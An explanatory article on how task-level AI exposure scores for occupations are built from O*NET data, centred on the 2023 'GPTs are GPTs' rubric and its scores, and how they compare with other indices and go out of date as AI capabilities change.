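# How quickly task-exposure estimates of AI and automation go out of date

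## What is a task-exposure estimate?

A task-exposure estimate is a score for how much of an occupation's work an artificial intelligence (AI) system could speed up or perform. Researchers build it from judgments about single tasks, such as drafting a contract or mending a roof, and combine those judgments into one number for each occupation, usually between 0 and 1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which introduces a new index of this kind, counts a task as exposed if people can do it much faster, at comparable quality, with help from an AI system. A high score means that AI could help with much of the work, not that anyone has bought the software or that workers are about to lose their jobs.

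The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have all used such scores, or similar ones, in their analyses of AI and employment (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*). The most widely used set dates from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in a project led from OpenAI, rated how exposed American occupations were to the language models of the time.

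### From jobs to tasks

Economists long described technology and work with production functions, equations that relate output to quantities of capital and labour. Early versions treated labour as a single input, and later ones split workers by skill. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues explain in *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, that neither version could show how work changed within an occupation. Bank tellers, for example, moved from handling cash to serving customers, and radiologists from reading film to planning interventions, while both kept their job titles.

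Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided jobs into tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. They concluded that computers could take over "routine" tasks, which a programmer can spell out in explicit rules, and would help people with the rest. Using data on American jobs from 1960 to 1998, they found that routine work declined from the 1970s on. Their model explained 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers after 1970. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name, which a single, permanent grade for each job would have missed.

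Later theorists added the employer's choice between workers and machines. In their models, a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, but it needs every task done. On a car assembly line, for example, welding the chassis can't replace fitting the brakes. As machines improve or get cheaper, they take over tasks one at a time, and the jobs that included those tasks change.

Some researchers still scored whole jobs after 2003. In a well-known 2017 study, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some entire occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical classifier to label the rest. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) objects that this confuses occupations with tasks, because a whole job often ended up as "high risk" once enough of its tasks looked automatable. Most later measures score something smaller than a job.

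The task view treats a job as the sum of the tasks on a list, and Eloundou and colleagues conceded that nobody knows how far this holds. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that a list of tasks leaves out tacit knowledge, trust between people, and the way one piece of work depends on the next. Their objection applies most to supervisors and others whose work is mostly judgment, and less to jobs that are close to a list of tasks.

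### What O\*NET holds

Most task-exposure estimates start from O\*NET (the Occupational Information Network), the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 of them used O\*NET data.

O\*NET lists 1,016 occupational titles and collects detailed data for 923 of them. Version 30.2, released in February 2026, has 18,796 task statements, according to O\*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026). Each statement belongs to one occupation, so researchers often call them occupation-task pairs. There are about twenty per occupation on average. The statements are short. Those for cardiologists include calculating valve areas from measurements of blood flow, advising patients on diet and hygiene, and giving emergency care after a cardiac arrest. Even a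 layperson can see that a language model could help more with some of these tasks than others, which is why estimating exposure task by task is attractive.

O\*NET also has ratings for many of the tasks, mostly from surveys of people who do the job. Workers report whether a task is relevant to their job, how important it is, and how often they do it, with frequency rated on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant and its average importance is 3.0 or higher. The others are "supplemental". O\*NET also describes the skills, abilities and knowledge each occupation requires, and its working conditions, such as how much of the job happens face to face. Some researchers score abilities instead of tasks, and others use the working conditions to keep a rater from assuming that every job is desk work.

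O\*NET describes American jobs in American terms, so a researcher in Denmark or India has to match its occupations to local ones, and some match poorly. Its staff also keep revising it. By O\*NET 31.0, released in August 2026, the number of task statements had changed to 18,838.

### The recipe

After listing the tasks, the researcher takes the second of four steps, which is to make an assumption about the AI that the tasks will be assessed against. These assumptions vary a good deal. Frey and Osborne's experts considered technology that existed or that they could foresee, generally within a couple of decades. Mouchel and colleagues specify a "2026 agentic AI system" with an ordinary browser and workspace tools, where "agentic" means that the software carries out a series of steps by itself instead of only answering questions.

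In the third step, a rater applies a rubric, which is a set of written rules for deciding whether a task is exposed. Researchers have used AI experts, ordinary workers and, increasingly, language models as raters. A common rule, which Eloundou and colleagues introduced, counts a task as exposed if AI can cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Under this rule, a task that AI shortens by 45% scores the same as one that AI cannot speed up at all. Many rubrics also give half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only if someone built extra software around it.

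The last step is arithmetic. If $s_i$ is the score of task $i$ and $w_i$ is that task's share of the job, with the shares adding up to 1, the occupation's exposure is

$$X = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

A hypothetical purchasing clerk has three tasks. Writing to suppliers takes 20% of the week and scores 1. Collecting current prices from suppliers' websites into a spreadsheet takes 50% and scores 0.5, because the AI assumed in the estimate would need additional software. Checking deliveries in the storeroom takes 30% and scores 0. Weighted by time, the clerk's exposure is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.45.

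The shares are themselves estimates. Mouchel and colleagues derive theirs from workers' answers to O\*NET surveys. ILO researchers use an international list of occupations that has no task weights, and they count every task in a job equally. The clerk would score 0.50 under that rule.

Researchers estimate a country's exposure by combining occupation scores with employment figures. One way is to average the scores, weighting each by the number of workers in the occupation. Another is to report the share of workers in occupations that score at or above a cut-off. In a country with 100,000 such clerks and 300,000 builders who score 0.05, average exposure is 0.15, but the share of workers at or above a cut-off of 0.5 is zero.

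### Capability baseline and vintage

An estimate's capability baseline is the AI system that the researchers assume. It can be a real product or an imagined one, and it always belongs to a particular time, even when the researchers do not state which one.

A chatbot of early 2023 that only took in and returned text could not open a supplier's website. To collect prices with it, the clerk would have had to paste in every page by hand, or a programmer would have had to connect the chatbot to the web, so the task earned half credit. An agent of 2026 can open the sites, find the prices and fill in the spreadsheet. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the definitions of their labels because an agent alone may now be able to do work that once required custom software. With full credit for that one task, the clerk's exposure rises from 0.45 to 0.70, even though the job has not changed.

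The national figures also change, but by very different amounts. Average exposure in the invented country rises from 0.15 to about 0.21, while the share of workers in occupations at or above 0.5 rises from zero to a quarter. A headline figure based on a cut-off can therefore stay the same for years and then jump when a single task changes.

A vintage is one dated release of an estimate, with its own capability baseline, task list, rubric and rater. All four can differ between releases. Suppose the clerk's 0.45 came from human raters in 2023 and the 0.70 from a language model in 2026. Some of the increase might then come from more generous scoring, and finding out how much would require having the old raters judge the new system or the new rater judge the old one.

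Baselines went out of date before chatbots existed. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as examples of work that computers could not do because it was not routine, though they qualified this with "at present" and "(yet)". By 2025 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues judged that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks was no longer enough for generative AI, because it learns implicit rules from large amounts of data and can do cognitive work that no programmer could have written instructions for.

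### Exposure, adoption, automation and job loss

Exposure is about what AI could do, while adoption is whether people and firms use it. Automation means that AI performs a task in a worker's place, and displacement means that a worker loses the job. Exposure does not always lead to adoption, adoption to automation, or automation to displacement, though it is easy to assume that exposed workers will lose their jobs.

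The purchasing clerk's employer may never adopt the agent. The agent costs money, the clerk's wage may be low, and the law or the firm's own rules may require a person to approve purchases. Exposure scores don't include wages, prices or regulations, so they cannot be used on their own to predict adoption. If the firm does adopt the agent, the clerk might still do every task but finish in half the time with its help, which is enough to count as exposure under the usual rubric. Even where AI takes over tasks, employment can still grow. The ILO points out that cheaper production can lower prices and raise demand, and that technology also creates new tasks.

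Workers can also lose their jobs when their tasks have low exposure. Typewriter mechanics cleaned typebars and repaired ribbon mechanisms, delicate manual work that computers never took over. The ILO notes that they lost their trade anyway because offices stopped using typewriters. An exposure score for ribbon repair would have been low and accurate, but mechanics could not have used it to foresee the loss of their trade.

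Some researchers instead measure observed exposure, by recording which tasks people bring to an AI service. This is closer to measuring adoption, though it covers only that service's users. Researchers who score what AI could do also interpret exposure differently. Some present it as a risk of automation, others as potential to assist workers, and others simply as potential for change. According to the ILO, policymakers frequently treat these as interchangeable.

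### A dated measurement that passes for a fixed trait

A task-exposure estimate is a measurement taken on a certain date, like a population count. Users often treat it as a permanent feature of the job, and ordinary research practice makes that easy. To study whether AI has affected hiring, an economist downloads a file with one exposure score per occupation, joins it to employment records by occupation code, and compares occupations with high and low scores. The joined table lists the score alongside wages and schooling, but usually doesn't record which AI system the raters had in mind.

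Lund and colleagues describe the 2023 scores as "fixed snapshots" that later studies use as inputs, often without the limitations that Eloundou and colleagues had stated. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, employment analysts were still using those scores in 2026, partly because nobody had designed the original measurement to be repeated. Mouchel and colleagues want researchers to reassess all such scores periodically.

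An old estimate can still be the right one for a study of the same period. In a study of hiring in 2023, for example, a newer score would count tools that employers did not have then. Old scores would also still rank occupations correctly if every score rose by the same amount, but in the invented country the clerk's score rose by 0.25 and the builder's did not change. Real rankings have shifted too. The ILO found that earlier measures of computerisation and automation put lower-paid, repetitive jobs at most risk, while recent measures of AI capability give the highest scores to better-paid analytical and managerial work. The methods changed along with the technology, so AI progress cannot explain the whole reversal.

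## How was the most widely used estimate built?

The 2023 scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of which tasks in American jobs people could do much faster with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The researchers, from OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, released their first results in March 2023. "GPT" in the title stands for both "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model, and "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for inventions such as printing and the steam engine that spread through a whole economy. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether language models could spread that widely. A rough score for every occupation was enough to answer that, but people have since used the scores for much finer questions.

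The estimate used O\*NET 27.2, which listed 19,265 tasks and 2,087 "detailed work activities". These activities are more general descriptions that several occupations can share.

### The test

The researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could let a worker do it in half the time at equal quality. They treated the quality as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

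Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could easily understand it, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' guesses. When they labelled some tasks themselves, they found that applying the rule was close to judging whether the model could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses the same labels but requires a time saving of only 25%.

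The researchers told raters to imagine a worker of average expertise with access to the language model, any software or hardware mentioned in the task description, and whatever a laptop normally offers, such as a microphone. The worker has no other physical tools.

Raters also had to imagine the model, which the instructions describe as "the most powerful OpenAI large language model". It takes in text and returns text, and it can help only with tasks where all the necessary background fits in about 2,000 words. It has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it.

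It is harder to say which product this was. When the raters did their work, the public could use models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family through ChatGPT and the OpenAI Playground, a web page for trying out models, but not the stronger GPT-4. The researchers had already seen GPT-4 in development, and they write that its abilities strongly motivated them. That knowledge may have influenced the labels. Later researchers have used different capability baselines. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, treat the scores for direct use of a chatbot as a measure of GPT-3.5, while Lund and colleagues measure later progress from GPT-4. Anyone measuring AI progress since the scores were made has to choose one of these starting points.

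### Four labels

Raters gave each task or activity one of four labels. The examples below come from the instructions themselves.

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time | An inspector cleans or repairs faulty products; more than half of the work needs hands |
| E1, direct exposure | A chatbot alone can halve the time | A computer scientist applies theory to create new technology; a model can learn the theory in training |
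| E2, exposure with added software | A chatbot alone may not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be | An allergist prescribes medication; a model can suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions, but a person must decide |
| E3, exposure with image capabilities | The model and an image system together save significant time | A worker reads text from PDFs or edits digital pictures |

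The researchers separated E3 from E2 to make rating easier, then merged the two for all their analyses. From here on, E2 includes E3.

Nobody timed a worker doing any of these tasks. The E1 label for the computer scientist's task rests on an argument about what a model could learn. Some labels depend on custom or law as well as technical ability. Raters had to give E0 to any task that requires a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration. The allergist's prescriptions are labeled E2 because a doctor has to make the final decision. A better model would not change that label unless the rules of medical practice changed too.

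### The human raters and GPT-4

The human raters mostly labelled the general activities, and the researchers then converted those labels into task scores. The researchers labelled the activities that plainly needed physical effort or manual skill. Contractors labelled the rest, along with some individual tasks, including those that O\*NET does not link to any activity. These contractors had experience judging the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for OpenAI's alignment work, which trains models to behave as people intend.

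Rating activities saved a lot of labour but lost information. O\*NET lists "Execute sales or other financial transactions" as a single activity, which for a gambling cage worker, who handles money in a casino, means cashing customers' cheques at a counter, while for an online merchant it means sending e-mail confirmations. A chatbot can help with the e-mails but not with the cheques, and the raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. The researchers tried several ways of converting the labels, but these made little difference to agreement with GPT-4. They eventually collected extra labels for the tasks with the most disagreement.

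An early version of GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation, which avoided the same ambiguity. The researchers gave it the human instructions, slightly reworded to bring its answers closer to a sample of their own labels, so its ratings were not fully independent of the human ones. They also ran a second prompt as a check.

Eloundou and colleagues present the human ratings as their main results but say that neither these nor the GPT-4 ratings are the definitive truth. They published both sets, and not all later researchers use the human one. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4 ratings. Two papers that cite "the Eloundou scores" may therefore rely on different raters.

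*Who Counts as Exposed?* objects that the 2023 labels rest on GPT-4's own assumptions, because the researchers gave it no outside evidence about what AI could do and did not ask for reasoning that others could check. It says a 48% score for general paediatricians may be too high. The objection is sound for GPT-4's ratings, but it does not address the human ratings, which have different weaknesses.

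### How far they agreed

The researchers compared two sets of labels at a time on three questions: whether a chatbot alone was enough (E1 or not), which of the labels E0, E1 and E2 applied, and whether the task was exposed at all (E0 or not). The numbers in brackets are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Comparison | E1 or not | Same label | E0 or not |
|---|---|---|---|
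| GPT-4 and humans | 80.8% (0.22) | 65.6% (0.59) | 82.1% (0.65) |
| GPT-4 with the second prompt and humans | 81.8% (0.22) | 65.6% (0.54) | 79.5% (0.59) |
| GPT-4 with each of its two prompts | 91.1% (0.61) | 76.0% (0.71) | 82.4% (0.68) |

The 80.8% agreement is only about six percentage points better than chance. Humans and GPT-4 each gave E1 to about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning E1 at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave E1 to only about a third of the tasks that humans labelled E1. Although the two raters found similar amounts of work that a chatbot could speed up by itself, they hardly agreed on which tasks these were. They did far better than chance on whether a task was exposed in any way.

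GPT-4's labels also depended on the prompt. Changing the prompt changed about a quarter of the labels and lowered the average occupation score from 0.33 to 0.26, even though AI had not become less capable between the two runs.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because the question is hard, even for specialists. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 people with research or industry experience in AI rated how far current systems could automate various tasks. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that later language models also produced different ratings from one another when applying the 2023 rubric.

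Eloundou and colleagues found much closer agreement between human raters and GPT-4 about occupations than about tasks. Opposite errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an average over twenty tasks, and very different occupations, such as roofer and translator, are easy to tell apart. Agreement was weaker at the top of the list, where readers tend to look. On the researchers' preferred score, the five most exposed occupations according to humans were survey researchers, writers, interpreters and translators, public relations specialists, and animal scientists. None of them appears in GPT-4's top five, which begins with mathematicians and blockchain engineers. In GPT-4's ratings, a chatbot alone could halve the time needed for every one of a mathematician's tasks. Human raters also considered all of those tasks exposed, but many only with added software.

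### Alpha, beta and zeta

The researchers made three scores from the labels. If $p_1$ is the share of an occupation's tasks labelled E1, and $p_2$ is the share labelled E2, then

$$\alpha = p_1, \qquad \beta = p_1 + 0.5\,p_2, \qquad \zeta = p_1 + p_2$$

Alpha covers only what a chatbot could do alone, and the researchers regard it as a lower bound. Zeta, which they regard as an upper bound, also gives full credit for tasks that need added software. Their preferred score, beta, gives those tasks a weight of 0.5, so it lies exactly halfway between the two. This weight, called the integration credit, is meant to reflect the extra investment the software requires.

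An imaginary press officer has five tasks of equal weight. Drafting press releases is rated E1. Summarising this week's news coverage is rated E2 because it requires recent facts, and searching the organisation's own archive is rated E2 because a chatbot cannot access it. Setting out chairs for a press conference and greeting the reporters in person are rated E0. One task in five is rated E1 and two in five are rated E2, so alpha is 0.2, beta is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and zeta is 0.6.

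For many of their results, the researchers counted O\*NET's core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. If the tasks involving chairs and greetings were supplemental, the press officer's scores would rise to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The choice of weights mattered little across the whole economy. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the 2024 version of the scores weighted tasks equally and that the results were not sensitive to this. Single occupations can still get odd scores. Eloundou and colleagues mention barbers, who scored fairly high when the calculation ignored how important each task was to the job.

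### The headline results

The paper's best-known result is that 80% of American workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and 19% are in occupations where at least half are. Both figures use the beta score. The other headline numbers use different scores and vary widely.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| About 15% of all tasks are exposed to a language model alone | Alpha |
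| 47% (humans) to 56% (GPT-4) of all tasks are exposed once added software counts | Zeta |
| 80% of workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed | Beta |
| 3% of workers have over half of their tasks exposed | Alpha, human ratings |
| 19% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed | Beta |
| Up to 49% of workers have half or more of their tasks exposed | Zeta, human ratings |

The last three rows measure nearly the same thing, but the result ranges from 3% to 49% depending on how much credit a task gets for software that somebody would have to build. In 2024 the journal *Science* published a version of *GPTs are GPTs* whose summary gave only the two extremes. It said that about 1.8% of jobs would have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and that this share rose to just over 46% with the software that existed or seemed likely to follow.

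The popular wording of the 19% figure also misdescribes beta slightly. An occupation reaches a beta of 0.5 if half of its tasks are rated E1 and the rest E0, or if all of its tasks are rated E2, so a beta of 0.5 does not mean that half of the tasks are exposed. The press officer, at 0.4, falls outside the 19% even though three out of five tasks are exposed in some way.

In the same scores, exposure tended to rise with wages and with the preparation a job requires. No workers in the occupations that need the least preparation had a beta above 0.5, compared with 34.5% of workers in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. Neither humans nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including stonemasons, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics.

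### What belongs to early 2023

The rubric's 50% rule, average worker and equal-quality condition could apply to any AI system. Its description of the model, however, fits only a short period, and many of the labels depend on that description.

| Assumption in the 2023 rubric | What it does to the labels |
|---|---|
| The model handles only text | Work with images cannot earn E1, only E3 and half credit |
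| About 2,000 words must hold all the context | Summarising a longer document counts as E2 |
| The model cannot look up facts from the past year | Writing a summary of current news counts as E2 |
| The model has no access to an organisation's files | Searching a firm's documents or data counts as E2 |
| The image system cannot take video or read exact measurements from a picture | Tasks that depend on either get no credit under E3 |
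| Useful software mostly does not exist yet | Raters have to imagine it |

One of these assumptions was out of date before the paper was finished. GPT-4 could already interpret images by August 2023, when the researchers revised the paper. They acknowledged this but left images out of alpha, and suggested that future work take such advances into account.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* uses a 2026 agent as its baseline and reserves E2 for tasks that need custom software, deeper connections to a company's systems, or internal data that the agent cannot reach. Looking up recent facts on the internet, which was an example of E2 in 2023, no longer qualifies.

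### A snapshot and a forecast in one number

A rater in early 2023 could have tested an E1 rating by pasting the task into ChatGPT. An E2 rating required a guess about the future, because the rater had to judge that somebody could build a suitable tool on top of the model and that the tool would halve the time the task took. The instructions required only that such software be "easy to imagine".

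This guess accounts for more than half of the average beta score. In the human ratings, the average occupation had a beta of 0.30, of which 0.14 came from E1 and 0.16 from half credit for E2. In GPT-4's ratings, E2 contributed 0.20 out of 0.34. Beta, the preferred score, therefore combines a measure of exposure as of early 2023 with a somewhat larger forecast.

The forecast has no date, which makes it very hard to check. Eloundou and colleagues say they do not predict when anyone will develop or adopt these systems. The half credit doesn't supply a date either, since it is neither a probability nor a delay. *Who Counts as Exposed?* describes the half credit as a choice that no data can settle. Humlum and Vestergaard avoided the problem in their study by using only E1, because it described the technology workers had at the time. They call E2 and E3 "forward-looking".

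The three scores change by different amounts when the imagined software arrives. Suppose the press officer's chatbot gains web search and access to the archive, so that both E2 tasks become E1. Alpha rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and beta from 0.4 to 0.6. Zeta stays at 0.6 because it already included those tasks in full.

Zeta could still understate what AI might do. Raters imagined new software built around the model described in the instructions, with that model's knowledge and limits, rather than a better model. If a later system can do something they labelled E0, all three scores are too low. The researchers warned that tasks which seemed out of reach might change with new capabilities, and that tasks which seemed exposed might run into unforeseen obstacles.

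### Did the raters know enough about the jobs?

The researchers also acknowledged that GPT-4's labels changed with the wording of the prompt, the order of its parts and the examples in it. They said humans and GPT-4 both tended to have trouble labelling three kinds of task: tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings; tasks where a rule or norm calls for human judgment or empathy, such as counselling; and tasks that older software already handles, such as making reservations.

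The main criticism of the human ratings is that the raters understood language models better than they understood the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues themselves acknowledged that their annotators were not occupationally diverse, and wrote that good labels would require people who do the work or know it in depth. *Who Counts as Exposed?* also argues that a fair test of such labels needs annotators with experience in the occupations. It is hard to guess whether an outsider's scores will be too high or too low. An outsider may think that an allergist's task is mostly writing the prescription and score it too high, or may score it too low by missing a tedious part of the job that a chatbot could easily take over.

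One way to answer the criticism is to ask workers the same question and compare their answers with the labels. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, lawyers, software developers and teachers. Workers judged, for six tasks from their own occupation, whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needs at equal quality, which is the E1 test. For comparison, the two economists had labelled the same 66 tasks with an adapted version of the 2023 prompt and had also rated them independently. The two sets of labels matched on every task.

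Workers broadly agreed with these ratings. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, workers and experts agreed on the exposure ranking of 78% of the tasks. Workers rated keeping order among pupils as the least exposed task and analysing clients' finances to plan a strategy as the most exposed. On average, they estimated that ChatGPT could halve the time needed for about 37% of tasks.

This is decent evidence that outsiders can rank office and teaching tasks roughly as the people who do them would. The range of work is narrow, because the economists chose only occupations in which ChatGPT could help with at least one task, so no roofers or nurses took part. The workers' answers are also an imperfect standard, since they said they were uncertain or very uncertain about roughly half of them, and people in the same occupation often gave very different estimates. The economists asked them only the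 E1 question, so the survey cannot be used to check the E2 labels that make up more than half of the average beta score.

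## How do the other major estimates compare, and how were they revised?

Reviews and employment research still cite four older estimates alongside the one by Eloundou and colleagues. Frey and Osborne circulated the first in 2013. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock published the second in 2018, followed by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, and then Michael Webb, all before ChatGPT was released.

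Public bodies have since produced their own estimates. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) revised the ILO's 2023 index. At the IMF, *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) adjusted Felten, Raj and Seamans's index, and *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) used that adjustment in a worldwide estimate. In the newest release, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts American occupations into four groups.

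| Estimate | Capability baseline | Unit scored | Rater | Headline result | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Technology that existed or that experts could foresee | Whole occupations | Machine-learning experts for 70, a classifier for the rest | 47% of US jobs at high risk | Arntz and colleagues' task-level reply, 2016: 9% |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018 | Machine learning of the late 2010s | Work activities | Crowd workers using experts' rubric | Most occupations have some suitable tasks; few have only suitable ones | None in common use |
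| Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018 and 2021 | AI applications of the 2010s | O\*NET abilities | Experts on AI progress, crowd workers on its relation to abilities | Well-paid desk jobs most exposed | Language and image versions, 2023 |
| Webb, 2019 | Inventions in AI patents | Tasks | Text matching by computer | Better-paid jobs more exposed to AI | Other researchers' versions with better text matching, 2024 |
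| ILO, 2023 | GPT-4 | Tasks in an international list | GPT-4 | 2.3% of world employment in the "automation" group | 2025: 3.3% in the highest of four groups |
| IMF, 2023 and 2024 | Felten, Raj and Seamans's | Occupations | None new | About 40% of world employment exposed | Itself a revision |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026 | Mid-2023 at the latest for three of five sources | Occupations | Five outside sources | 206 occupations in the top group | First release |

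The headline results measure different things, so they do not form a single series from 2013 to 2026. Of the sources in the table, only the ILO has scored the same list of tasks at two dates, using a different AI baseline each time.

### Expert labels and a task-level reply

Frey and Osborne's experts labelled 70 of 702 occupations as fully automatable or not. A classifier then learned how those labels related to nine O\*NET ratings, including the manual dexterity, originality and persuasion a job requires, and gave every occupation a probability of computerisation. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which Frey and Osborne called high risk. A probability of 0.9 meant that the occupation closely resembled those the experts had labelled automatable, not that machines could do 90% of its tasks.

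Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in a 2016 OECD paper, objecting that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks, then calculated a risk for each worker's job. They rated about 9% of jobs as high risk on average across 21 OECD countries, and about the same share in the United States.

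The 47% estimate and the later 9% estimate are based on the same 70 labels, and so on the same judgment of what technology could do. The drop came entirely from a change in method. No revision since 2023 has changed a comparable headline figure as much, even though AI has changed enormously.

### A rubric for machine learning

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock wrote their rubric for supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from many examples with known answers. For instance, it can learn to spot fraudulent payments from past payments that people have labeled honest or fraudulent. The rubric is a list of statements about a task, and a rater scores how well each one applies. A task scores higher if its inputs and outputs are well defined, if plenty of digital examples exist, and if someone can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. It scores lower if it requires long chains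 of reasoning or wide background knowledge.

Reviewers disagree about who the raters were, and the ILO's 2026 brief calls the study crowdsourced in one place and lists it under expert assessment in another. Both descriptions are partly right, because specialists wrote the rubric and online crowd workers applied it to O\*NET's work activities.

The scores vary mostly within broad groups of occupations and differ little between them. This fits the technology of 2018, when a firm needed a separate model and dataset for each narrow prediction task. Almost every office had some tasks of this kind, but almost no occupation consisted entirely of them.

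### Matching patents to tasks

Webb based his scores on patents rather than people's opinions. He found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, and measured how much these overlapped with pairs from O\*NET's task statements. A hypothetical patent titled "Method for diagnosing disease with a neural network" would yield the pair "diagnose, disease" and raise the score of any occupation whose tasks include diagnosing disease. Webb used the same method to create separate scores for software and robots.

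Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and architecture and engineering scored as the groups most exposed to AI, and office support and production work also scored fairly high. The capability baseline is what inventors had patented by the late 2010s, so a researcher could in principle update it by adding newer patents. In 2024 two other teams refined the matching by using language models to compare the meaning of patents and tasks. This catches similarities that word pairs miss but makes it harder to see why a given task scored high.

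The ILO points out that many patented inventions never reach the market, and that companies often keep important AI systems secret or release them openly without a patent. A patent count could therefore miss much of what language models can do, even if the patents are recent.

### Abilities instead of tasks

Felten, Raj and Seamans scored the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. They chose AI applications, including image recognition and language modelling, whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, had tracked. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, judged how closely each application was related to each ability.

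In the 2021 version, if $r_{ij}$ is how closely application $i$ is related to ability $j$, the exposure of that ability is

$$A_j = \sum_i r_{ij}$$

and the exposure of occupation $k$ is the weighted average

$$F_k = \frac{\sum_j w_{jk} A_j}{\sum_j w_{jk}}$$

where $w_{jk}$ reflects how much the occupation depends on the ability. An ability contributes the same $A_j$ to every job that needs it. The rating for oral comprehension is the same for a call-centre agent as for a hostage negotiator.

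In 2023 the three researchers released one version of their index for language models and another for image generators. Both applications were already on their earlier list, so they could replace the sum $A_j$ with the ratings for only one application. This made the index more specific to generative AI, but the ratings were still judgments made before ChatGPT. Gmyrek and colleagues note that the adjustment did not greatly change which occupations were exposed.

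A later analysis, *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026), suggests why. It found that a single underlying factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among the applications in the index. Crowd workers who considered an ability close to language modelling generally considered it close to the other applications too, so using one application gives nearly the same ranking as adding them all up. The method could therefore barely register the improvement in AI that prompted the 2023 revision.

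### The human strengths that did not last

Frey and Osborne's experts assumed that most creative, social and non-routine cognitive work would stay out of reach of automation. According to the ILO, writing, analysis and reasoning get high exposure scores in newer estimates. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock's rubric also treated long reasoning and broad background knowledge as obstacles, but a language model can provide much of both. It also doesn't need new labelled examples for every task, because a user can describe the task in words.

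Manual skill held up better as a barrier to automation, and early estimates sometimes underestimated it. Gmyrek and colleagues cite garment production, which earlier studies often marked for automation without considering how hard it is for a machine to stitch limp fabric.

The work rated most at risk shifted from low-paid in the older measures to well-paid in the newer ones. The correlations between pay and exposure below come from the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, as the ILO's brief reports them. A negative number means that lower-paid occupations tend to score higher.

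| Index | First released | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 2018 | −0.07 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 2018 | 0.54 |
| Webb | 2019 | 0.27 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | 0.42 |
| ILO | 2023 | 0.28 |

Much of the shift towards well-paid work comes from a change in the question being asked. Frey and Osborne asked which whole jobs a machine could take over. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked which abilities AI research was related to, and the areas of research on their list had more to do with perceiving, reading and reasoning than with lifting. They built their index, which has the strongest positive correlation, years before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't explain the reversal.

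### The ILO's index, 2023 and 2025

The ILO built its first index almost entirely from GPT-4's scores for some 3,000 task descriptions in ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. The scores ran from 0 (generative AI cannot automate the task) to 1 (it could do the task without a human operator). This is a more demanding test than Eloundou and colleagues' 50% rule.

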